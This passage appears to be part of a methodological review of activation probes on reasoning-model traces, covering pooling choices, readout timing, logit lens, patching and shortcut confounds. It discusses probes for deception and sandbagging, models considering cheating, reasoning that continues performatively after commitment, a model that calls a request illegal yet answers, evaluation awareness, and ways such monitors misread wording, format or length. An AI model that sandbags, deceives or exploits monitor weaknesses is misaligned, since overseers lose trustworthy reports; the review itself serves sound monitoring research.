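Parameter count can't explain the loss either. With 600 distances per token, the attention probe had only about 1,200 learned values. On ordinary activations it would have had several thousand, yet it nearly matched mean pooling. The failure therefore came from combining attention with these distance features. Training may also have been too short, since 600 examples in batches of 64 allow at most 200 updates in 20 passes. The paper does not establish whether the cause is the amount of data, the regularisation or something else.

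### A fair test on long traces

No published study appears to have measured how these features improve with the number of labelled long traces. In the closest experiment, McKenzie and colleagues varied the size of the training set for their probes on short texts. The mean probe did best on small sets, while softmax and attention needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best scores. Softmax has exactly as many learned values as the mean, so the number of learned values can't explain why it needs more data. The reason may be that its weights depend on the direction it is still learning, so a poor early direction also selects the wrong tokens.

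A similar test on reasoning traces could use one model, 4,200 questions and one trace of about 10,000 tokens per question. The researcher would reserve 1,000 questions for testing and train a probe on each feature using the same training sets, which would double in size from 25 to 3,200 questions, each containing the smaller ones. Storing the activations for every token would take 344 GB per layer, less than McKenzie and colleagues used.

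All features should use the same layer and, where possible, the same classifier and training method. Each feature needs its own penalty, chosen using only the training questions, because a penalty that suits the mean may be too weak for eight attention heads. The labels used to choose the penalty count towards the total. Repeating the test with ten different draws of training questions would show how much the result depends on which questions were drawn, which matters most for the smallest training sets.

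The test set should stay large even when the training set is small. With 500 positive and 500 negative test traces, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014. With only ten positives, the standard error is about 0.08, which is larger than most differences between features.

Two variations would make the results more useful. One would keep the number of traces fixed but take ten from each question, to measure how much additional attempts at the same question help. The other would make positives rare, with and without class balancing, to test whether attention still does worse when all probes use the same weighting.

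Token-specific features may require labels for individual steps, so they need a separate comparison by cost. At the one cent per step that Nikankin and colleagues paid, labelling a 100-step trace costs $1. If a program can check final answers almost for free, the same dollar could pay for many more traces with trace-level labels.

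## Can the feature show where in the trace a state arises?

A running readout can show when a probe first detects a state, but the state may have arisen earlier. The summary feature also affects how precisely the probe locates that point. Some features take thousands of tokens to respond to a change, and others keep responding long after it has ended.

### How quickly running readouts respond

With mean pooling, each new token counts for less as the trace grows. After 9,900 tokens, the next 100 make up 1% of the average.

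Suppose token scores average −1 for 9,900 tokens, rise to an average of 3 for 100 tokens while the model considers cheating, and then return to −1. Each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives typical readings.

| Running readout | Before the passage | At its end | 1,000 tokens later | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0.01 |
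| Highest token score so far | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Mean of the last 100 tokens | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Latest token | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Attention, if the 100 tokens have a rating advantage of 5 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The mean hardly moves. Even if the scores stayed at 3, it would take 3,300 tokens to reach zero. The cumulative maximum rises quickly but never falls, so it can show when an episode starts but not when it ends, and a later, weaker episode does not change the maximum.

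The 100-token window reaches zero after 25 tokens of the passage. A 400-token window halves the noise but reaches zero only at the end of the passage. Reading only the latest token avoids the delay, but noise alone would push 16% of ordinary tokens above zero. Real readings can jump even more because neighbouring tokens have different roles. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that only the single-token readout was unstable.

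Kramár and colleagues show that the running attention score is a moving average with a variable decay rate. It responds quickly if the new tokens have high ratings. In the example, the 100 tokens have 60% of the weight at the end of the passage and still have 58% after another 1,000 tokens. The score therefore stays high after the model drops the idea, unless the tokens where it does so also get high ratings.

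*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that averages over windows with softmax weights, a compromise between forgetting earlier windows and remembering them. One strong window can dominate the score, but the score falls gradually as ordinary windows accumulate.

### Splitting the score among tokens

An attention probe with a linear readout outputs a sum over tokens plus a constant, b, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each token contributes. Each token's contribution is its weight, a_t, times its value, v·h_t. A token with 60% of the weight and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with 5% of the weight and a value of 4 contributes 0.20. A heat map of the weights alone would highlight the first token, even though the second contributes more.

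Even the product can mislead, because a token with a positive contribution can still lower the running score. In the earlier three-token example, the values are 3, 0 and 1 and the contributions are 2.36, 0 and 0.11. The last token lowered the score from 2.64 to 2.47 because its value is below the average and it reduced the first token's weight.

The contributions also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Because the weights add up to 1, subtracting 2 from every value and adding 2 to b leaves the output unchanged, but the last token's contribution becomes −0.11. One way around this is to delete the token, rescale the other weights and see how much the score changes. With u_t for the token's value and s for the weighted average, the token's effect is

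a_t(u_t − s) / (1 − a_t)

For the last token this gives −0.17, which matches the drop in the running score.

Max pooling over token scores assigns the whole score to one token. Taking the maximum separately in each dimension can draw values from up to 4,096 different tokens. The score can still be divided exactly among those tokens, but the result may be too scattered to interpret.

All these calculations explain the probe's score. They don't explain how the model arrived at the activations.

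### A readable signal may have come from elsewhere

Suppose a model settles on answer B at token 800 and writes "so it must be B" at token 6,000. The later activation can contain B because the model attends to earlier tokens, and a probe may detect B only there, where it is needed to predict the next word. The activation at token 800 may contain the same information in a direction the probe doesn't detect. A reliable high score at token 6,000 therefore shows that the information existed by then, but not when it first appeared.

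The information may also have no effect where a probe finds it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this on addition problems, using two training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The probes had to detect whether a column receives or passes on a carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when the digits add up to 10 or more.

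At the last prompt token, average accuracy was 71% to 74%, compared with 55% to 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, it was 57% to 61%. Dalton's interventions did not support the inference from these scores that the model handles carries at the end of the prompt. When Dalton moved the activation there along the probe's direction to reverse an incoming carry, the model's preference for the correspondingly changed answer rose no more than with random directions. The same was true at the later positions tested. Each intervention changed one token at one layer, so it could have missed a mechanism spread over several tokens.

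### Reasoning Theater

Boppana and colleagues used running readouts to compare what a model's activations and its text each reveal about its eventual answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

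They trained their attention probes, one per layer, on random prefixes of MMLU traces to predict the model's eventual answer, whether right or wrong. They tested the probes on 528 new MMLU traces and, without retraining, on 157 GPQA traces.

Two other methods predicted the answer at the same points. Forced answering ended the reasoning early and read the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the answer the model seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

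For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe averaged 88.0% accuracy across all positions. The best linear probe on single tokens reached 31.9%, and attention probes trained on random labels reached 28.2%, about chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that no single activation reliably holds the answer at arbitrary positions, so a probe has to combine tokens.

That conclusion applies to one linear probe used at every position. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. got high scores from single tokens by training separate probes for fixed positions. The linear probe also used training settings tuned for the attention probe, and scores depend heavily on these settings. With a learning rate 100 times lower, the attention probe scored only 25.5%.

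The attention probe's success doesn't show where in the trace the answer arises either. Its input includes the question, and it predicted the answer well above chance before the reasoning began. If most of its attention weight stays on a few tokens of the question, the readout at token 5,000 will be high whatever the recent activations contain. Splitting the score by token would show whether this happens.

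#### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compare how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace. The table gives the average difference in slope, where a value near zero means two methods improve at about the same rate.

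| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the text goes on deliberating after the model is already confident. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 reasons performatively much more on MMLU than on GPQA. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, where the difference on GPQA is still about half the difference on MMLU.

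The slope difference doesn't measure constant gaps, so a monitor that always trailed the probe by 30 percentage points would score zero. Some of the monitor's delay on MMLU also comes from its instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

The probes were less accurate on GPQA, at 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. Poor transfer from MMLU could explain part of the slower rise, but not all of it, because forced answering shows the same pattern without a trained probe.

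Among versions of Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average probe accuracy on MMLU also rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion. In the smallest model, the answer became readable mostly in the second half of the trace.

#### Reversals in the text

Reasoning traces often contain phrases like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". To find out whether these phrases reflect real uncertainty, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every paragraph in which the model backtracked, had a sudden insight or reconsidered. They classed a trace as confident if the probe gave its top answer at least 90% throughout.

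On MMLU, 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces were confident. These had 0.020 reversals per paragraph (one every 50 paragraphs), compared with 0.045 in the others (about one every 22). GPT-OSS had more reversals overall, but its confident traces also had fewer than the others (0.053 and 0.096 per paragraph).

Reversals are therefore more common when the probe is less confident. But a ratio of about two to one doesn't support the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that reversals occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. Question difficulty may also both lower the probe's confidence and cause reversals, without either influencing the other.

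Reconsiderations did not consistently follow shifts in the probability of the leading answer. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points, then checked for reconsiderations within the next ten paragraphs. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of windows without a shift, but on GPQA they were less common after a shift. Changing the threshold or the window length also changed the results substantially.

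The probe's prediction changes only when new tokens gain enough weight, so a shift in the model could appear late or not at all. Two printed examples show how much traces can differ. In one, the probe gives the same answer over 90% confidence from the first paragraph onward, while the text goes through all four options three times. In the other, the probe's prediction and the text both change when the model notices that a question is about Python 3 instead of Python 2.

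#### Stopping early

A readout that predicts the answer can save tokens even if it can't show where the answer came from. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe's confidence reached a threshold and used the probe's answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract reports different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, but doesn't state the thresholds.

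### Predicting an answer before the model commits to it

Suppose a well-calibrated probe gives answer B a probability of 90% after 500 tokens. It will be right in 90 of 100 such traces. The model could have already settled on an answer in all 100, with the probe misreading ten of them, or it could have settled in none, with each trace having a 90% chance of ending in B.

Generating many continuations from the same prefix would help separate these cases, but even 100 identical answers don't prove that the model has already worked out the answer. A model that is about to add two numbers may get the same sum every time, even if it hasn't started the addition when the prefix ends.

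*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the moment when the model's own preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable. It measures that preference at each point before the answer appears by adding up the probabilities of different wordings of each answer. This measure is closer to commitment than a trained probe's prediction, though the paper doesn't claim that the preference causes the final answer.

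Forced answers can also mislead. On 100 of Dalton's addition problems, the two checkpoints were right 99% and 98% of the time without any reasoning. When Dalton gave them two-thirds of a reasoning trace and then asked for the answer, accuracy was 17% to 22%, compared with 89% to 96% after the complete trace. Dalton suggests that a partial calculation can shift the output towards an intermediate number. Boppana and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace.

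*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* forces the model to answer after every sentence, then labels the sentence at which confidence in an answer rises most. On GPT-OSS-20B's traces for MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the change was usually abrupt. However, the study excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes the cases where the answer is available from the start.

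Probes trained on these labels rarely fired at the exact sentence. On MATH-500 they did so in 27% of traces for GPT-OSS-20B, 15% for Gemma 4 26B and 4% for Qwen3-14B. They fired early in only 2% to 16% of traces, so most errors were delays. The median delays were 9%, 30% and 19% respectively, apparently as a share of the trace, although the table's caption gives the unit as steps.

The study also corrupted numbers in the text on either side of the boundary. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 72% of runs on AIME problems when half of the numbers after the boundary were corrupted. It kept its answer in only 27% when the trace was cut at the boundary and half of the numbers before it were corrupted. The earlier text matters more, but the later text still has an effect, since corrupting it changed the answer in 28% of runs.

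### The logit lens

The logit lens reads an activation without a trained probe. A language model predicts the next token by normalising the last layer's activation and multiplying it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens does the same to an earlier layer's activation, showing how probable each token would be if the model stopped at that layer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used it on nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of every step, they read the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. On average, the two tests gave the same result for 61.9% of steps.

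A low agreement rate doesn't show whether the probability rose before or after the answer appeared in the text. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the probability exceeds 0.3 from step 3 on, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The two tests disagree on steps 3 to 7, so they agree on 50% of steps. They would also agree on 50% if the answer first appeared at step 3, perhaps in a list of options, and the probability exceeded 0.3 only from step 8 on.

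Li and colleagues recorded 168,302 mismatch events and attribute 58.0% of them to text that continues after the model has committed. But the criterion for this category requires only that the tests disagree and that the probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next, so a step also qualifies if the answer is already in the text and the probability stays low. About 85% of these events come from traces in which the probability did not cross the threshold at least two steps before the answer appeared in the text. This weakens the study's main interpretation, because it is hard to reconcile with a long stretch of unnecessary text after an early decision.

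The logit lens expresses an activation in terms of possible next tokens, and the next token after a completed step is usually a line break or the start of another sentence. A low probability for the answer may therefore mean only that the model isn't about to write it. Because the study tracks only the correct answer, it also can't detect when a model commits to a wrong one.

Li and colleagues also ran causal checks. Replacing the text of steps that belonged only to the 58% category barely changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that the final answer doesn't depend much on those steps. Accuracy was also 7.8 percentage points higher when the trace was cut at one of them than at a random step, although that comparison could favour steps that come later in the trace.

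For another check, they changed the activation along the answer token's direction, d:

h′ = h − α(h·d)d

With α = 1, this removes the component. With α = 10, it leaves a component nine times as large in the opposite direction. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one with the largest effect. The most extreme result came from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on a planning task, where correctness changed in 11 of 20 examples. The direction can affect the answer, but the largest effect from several strong interventions is poor evidence for when the model normally commits to an answer.

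### Moving one activation into another run

Activation patching tests an activation's effect by copying it into another run of the same model. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) applies it to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models can solve problems step by step when asked, though neither is a reasoning model.

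The model first reasons through a problem while the program saves the activation of every token. The model then receives the same problem with an instruction to give only the final number. At one layer, the program replaces the activation of the last prompt token with a saved activation from the reasoning and lets the model continue. The patch succeeds if the answer is now correct. The researchers repeated this for every token in the reasoning at about half of the layers.

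Without a patch, the answer-only prompt gave 8.7% accuracy for Llama and 19.8% for Qwen. With patches, at least one attempt succeeded on 99.5% of problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen, including many that the model had got wrong in its original reasoning.

These two figures sound more impressive than they are. A trace of 200 tokens and 16 layers allows 3,200 attempts. If each had an independent chance of only 0.2%, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. The success rate per patch is more informative, and it was highest for activations from the first quarter of the reasoning:

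| Source of the activation | Success, Llama | Success, Qwen | Llama then reasons in full | Success when Llama gives only an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 33.6% | 36.0% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that information for solving the problem is concentrated in early tokens. The last two columns suggest a different explanation. Activations from the first quarter more often make Llama reason in full despite the instruction, and those attempts succeed 67% of the time. When Llama gives only an answer, patches from the first three quarters succeed about as often as the unpatched prompt (8.7%), and only those from the last quarter do clearly better. Early activations may therefore restart the reasoning, while some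 late ones carry the answer.

The effect of a length limit fits this reading. When Llama could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, late activations recovered the most problems, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. When Llama could write longer answers, the best single combination in the first quarter recovered 71% to 80% of problems, while no single combination in the later quarters recovered more than 24%.

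Success also varied with the type of token. Patches from verbs succeeded 42% of the time in Llama and 47% in Qwen, but patches from numbers used in a calculation succeeded only 13% and 12% of the time. A probe trained only on the numbers in a trace could therefore miss the activations that most affect later reasoning. Success rates were highest in the middle and late layers.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors produced the right answer in 20.7% of cases, so an activation's content matters. Disrupting the answer-only prompt also helps, though. The control left out patches that had failed, so it doesn't measure the overall success rate of random vectors.

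Patching shows that an activation saved from one run is enough to change the outcome of another. It doesn't show that the information arose at the token where the activation was saved, because the activation may already include results from earlier tokens.

Testing where a state arises requires changing an earlier part of the same trace. Dalton did something similar by keeping the text fixed, blocking all later attention to one passage, and measuring how the model's later predictions changed. A researcher could use the same block and measure a probe's later scores instead. If blocking tokens 700 to 900 removes a signal at token 6,000, the signal depends on that passage. If the signal doesn't change, the passage may still be the origin, because another passage may have carried the same information forward before the block took effect.

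## Does the probe read an internal state or the wording of the trace?

A model computes its activations from the prompt and the trace, so they contain nothing that someone with the same text and weights couldn't recompute. In practice, a probe's value depends on how hard the information is to extract from the text. A probe that detects a conclusion the model hasn't written down can give a monitor new information. A few lines of code could replace a probe that detects a word, a layout or the length of the trace, and such a probe may fail when the model words its reasoning differently.

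### A shortcut for every summary

Mean pooling picks up what most tokens share, including topic and style. If the deceptive texts in a dataset are dialogues and the honest ones are exam answers, their averages will differ even if the activations contain no information about deception. The maximum tends to rise with trace length, so it can separate long traces from short ones. The final token reflects how the text ends, for instance with a letter, a number or a closing tag. An attention probe can put most of its weight on one word, such as "illegal", if that word is more common in one class.

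A probe's perfect score can depend on a few words. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts as more malicious than the malicious ones, so the removal did more than delete a cue. It may have left the malicious prompts with fewer suspicious words than the harmless ones.

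Dataset format can also produce a perfect score. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* used 250 questions for each of three kinds of reasoning (deductive, inductive and abductive), with each kind taken from a different dataset. Probes identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

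The paper concludes that format explains the whole separation, but this test can't establish that. Each kind of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so subtracting the effect of the dataset also subtracts any linear effect of the kind of reasoning. Separating the two explanations requires data with several kinds of reasoning in the same format.

### When the trace has already stated the answer

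Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces on questions with four options. In 900 of them, the last sentence names an option, in the form "So the answer is B.", and the model's final answer is that option. The other 100 traces never name an option. A probe at the final token detects the letter just written and guesses at random when there is none. It predicts 900 + 25 = 925 of the final answers correctly, an accuracy of 92.5%.

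A program that searches the trace for "the answer is" would do as well as the probe. On the 100 traces without a stated answer, the probe is right 25% of the time, which is chance. The pooling method also matters. The closing sentence has about six tokens, which make up 0.06% of an average over 10,000 tokens, so mean pooling would mostly miss it, while an attention probe could easily learn to find it.

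The activation at "is" already has to predict the letter, so cutting the trace just before the letter isn't enough. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) measured how strong this effect can be by training small probes on single tokens from Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning about synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, the probes identified it 18.2% of the time, about chance. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

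They then chose the token just before the trace first names a wrong candidate, when it has not yet mentioned the right one, so that the next candidate in the text differs from the final answer. At this token they trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer.

| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
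| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

In these puzzles, a high score just before a candidate's name reflects the next word much more than a decision. But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, using an attention probe over all the text so far, the final answer was easier to predict than the next letter mentioned. Where the two differed, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat it by only 23.0.

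The lead for the final answer was 40.2 points even before the trace mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so the probe wasn't simply solving the questions. The model, task, positions and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, and Han and colleagues can't say which change reversed the order.

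### Predicting unsafe responses

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared probes with human readers and text classifiers on a task where the trace can mislead. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models and predicted whether each response would be safe, which usually means a refusal. In one example from the paper, the model writes in its trace that the request is illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but then gives the instructions anyway.

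Their summary feature was the last-layer activation at the final token of the last sentence read so far. They reduced it to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis and trained a logistic regression on the result. For a complete trace, this is a final-token feature.

To get more labels, they cut each trace after every sentence, had the model respond from each cut, and used an automatic judge to label the responses. With traces of up to 500 tokens, 313 prompts gave 10,263 examples for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. They tested on held-out prompts.

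For the comparison with people, every method had 100 training examples and 60 test examples. Seven computer science students took part. Their average F1 score for the safe class was 52 among those who could study the labelled examples and 57 among those who couldn't. The probe beat both groups and GPT-4.1, which had the 100 examples in its prompt. Some students relied on the length of the trace or on words like "illegal", but neither predicted the response consistently.

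The next table gives F1 scores on the full data for three collections of harmful requests, again for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model.

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing "safe" at its training frequency | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the traces' text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier applied to the trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
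| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe had the highest F1 for all five models, but F1 depends on the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds, and by that measure the probe scored lower on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 than a harmfulness classifier that flags a trace for its worst paragraph (52.7 against 53.2, and 54.2 against 61.1). For those two models, the probe's lead in F1 may come mostly from a better threshold.

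Chan and colleagues also applied probes to partial traces. F1 for the 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The starting score means that the prompt alone already predicts much of the outcome. In a separate test on longer traces, probes predicted a response 50 sentences ahead with an F1 of 50 to 60 when given 30 to 40 sentences, compared with 35 to 40 when given at most five.

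Probes trained on complete traces did even better at this early prediction than probes trained for that task. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's stance may be largely settled early. A request that the model nearly always refuses would produce the same pattern, because the response would be predictable at every point in the trace.

### What a win over text classifiers means

A better text classifier might match the probe, because the text methods in this comparison had limitations. The harmfulness classifiers were trained to classify responses, not to predict them from a trace. GPT-4.1-nano had at most 100 examples to learn from. ModernBERT was trained on the same labels as the probe, but its results were unstable, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points on SORRY-Bench.

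The probe's lead suggests that the activations make something easier to read, perhaps how this particular model tends to proceed after calling a request illegal. A text classifier could learn that habit too, given enough of the model's traces. One way to check is to train a probe on the activations of a different model reading the same traces. When Nikankin and colleagues did this to predict the importance of reasoning steps, the probe worked about as well.

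Simple text features can even predict correctness better than a probe on the activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logic problems, then predicted which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so most errors were visible in the text.

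Villuri and colleagues then designed a task in which the model's answer didn't reveal whether a conclusion was true. Qwen3-0.6B was asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered yes all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were false. A probe still separated true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data, while word overlap between conclusion and premises reached only 0.759. The probe scored 0.897 on 73 false conclusions made from almost exactly the same words as the true ones, so word choice can't explain its success.

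But the probe found little that wasn't already in the model's output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and the model answered yes every time only because the threshold was badly placed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the output reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. Anyone claiming that a probe reveals hidden knowledge should therefore compare the probe with the model's output probabilities as well as with the text.

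### One template, two averages

A change in wording can raise a probe's score under one summary and lower it under another. The evidence is a small single-author study posted on a forum. The author trained deception probes on 287 role-playing responses from data released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions. In the deceptive test responses, the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly.

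In an earlier experiment on five models, such probes had ranked deceptive responses below honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The author suspected a format mismatch, because the probes were trained on free dialogue and tested on structured answers. The follow-up replaced each test response with a fixed sentence stating the selected answer and kept the original label. One probe averaged activations over the whole response, and a separately trained probe averaged them over only the final four tokens.

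The author picked the four-token window using a different Llama model, then froze the analysis, including its main measure, before running it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Correcting an error in how the code assembled some training responses changed the difference to 0.395.

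This confirms that the template's effect depended on the pooling rule in this setup, but the cause remains unknown. The template changed the length and the position of the answer, and it also deleted the reasoning on which the response's label was based. A sentence that only states an answer isn't recognisably deceptive. The study covers one template and one confirmation model, and in exploratory tests on Gemma 2 9B the template barely changed the whole-response score.

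None of the four scores would make a useful detector, either. Knowing only which dataset a question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946.

### Words that trigger "reasoning" features

Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a few active features, and researchers who use them hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing. Some have reported features that represent reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) tests whether such features respond to reasoning or to the words that accompany it.

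They scored each text by a feature's highest activation at any token (max pooling) and selected the 100 features that differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words, such as "wait" and "let", into the ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

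That range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect. The paper also scored each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting words. Max pooling makes a feature especially easy to trigger because one word is enough. In an average, three words inserted into a 64-token passage would have only 4.5% of the weight.

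Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. Gemini 3 Pro wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate a feature, such as a complaint about a coffee machine that begins with "Okay". It also reworded real reasoning so that the feature might stay inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, though, since the search for counterexamples could run for ten rounds and a useful but imperfect detector would fail.

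Ma and colleagues' result shows that a feature can separate reasoning from ordinary text without tracking reasoning. Activations may still contain information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be spread across many features, which a trained probe could combine.

### Controls and their gaps

The most basic control is a classifier that uses only the text. A common version is a linear classifier trained on word counts, with rare words given more weight. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues detected high-stakes conversations significantly better than such a classifier. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

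The text classifier needs the same text as the probe. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a word-count classifier modestly before the reasoning and by a wide margin after it. But the classifier apparently received only the prompt, so the probes' larger lead after the reasoning could come from words in the trace. Even with identical text, a word-count classifier misses word order and meaning, so beating it rules out only the simplest shortcuts.

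Length needs its own baseline because it can predict correctness very well. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length alone reached an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500 for eight models. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.474 after controlling for length. Subhnil and colleagues found that no single probe they tested located the failing step of a trace better than a rule based only on trace length. For token-specific features, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that uses only position.

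Correcting for length can also remove a real signal. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the correction can't distinguish a confounder from a link in the causal chain. If uncertainty makes a model write more, correcting for length removes part of the uncertainty signal the probe was supposed to detect. Changing the length directly would help separate the two cases.

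Shuffling the training labels shows whether the probe and the test procedure can produce a good score when the labels are unrelated to the activations. When Han and colleagues did this with the next option letter in a DeepSeek model's traces, accuracy was 42.6% instead of the expected 33.3%, because models tend to discuss the options in order. They therefore didn't use that experiment as evidence. But even accuracy near chance on this control doesn't rule out that the probe reads wording. Shuffling breaks the label's link to length as well as its link to internal state, so a probe that reads only length would also pass.

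A low score also needs a control, because the probe may be insensitive. Han and colleagues tested this by adding a known answer signal to the activations in their puzzles. At about a thirtieth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on the final answer from 22.1% to 24.9%. Accuracy reached 31.7% at a tenth of full strength and 97.5% at full strength. The probe can detect this kind of signal, but it could still miss an answer that the model represents differently.

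If a trace states its answer, a researcher can delete the sentences that state it or exclude the whole trace, as Sarfati and colleagues did with forecasts. After a deletion, the model must reprocess the shortened text, because activations from later in the original trace may already contain the deleted answer. The remaining text may still reveal the answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), a second model answered questions with the help of a trace, and removing every explicit statement of the answer from the trace changed the second model's accuracy on a logic benchmark by only about half a percentage point.

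Matched templates hold the format constant while varying the property of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, where one prompt refers to a test and the other to ordinary use. The probe therefore can't use format as a shortcut, but it may detect only the words that mention the test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies format and context separately and finds that the usual probes mostly track benchmark format.

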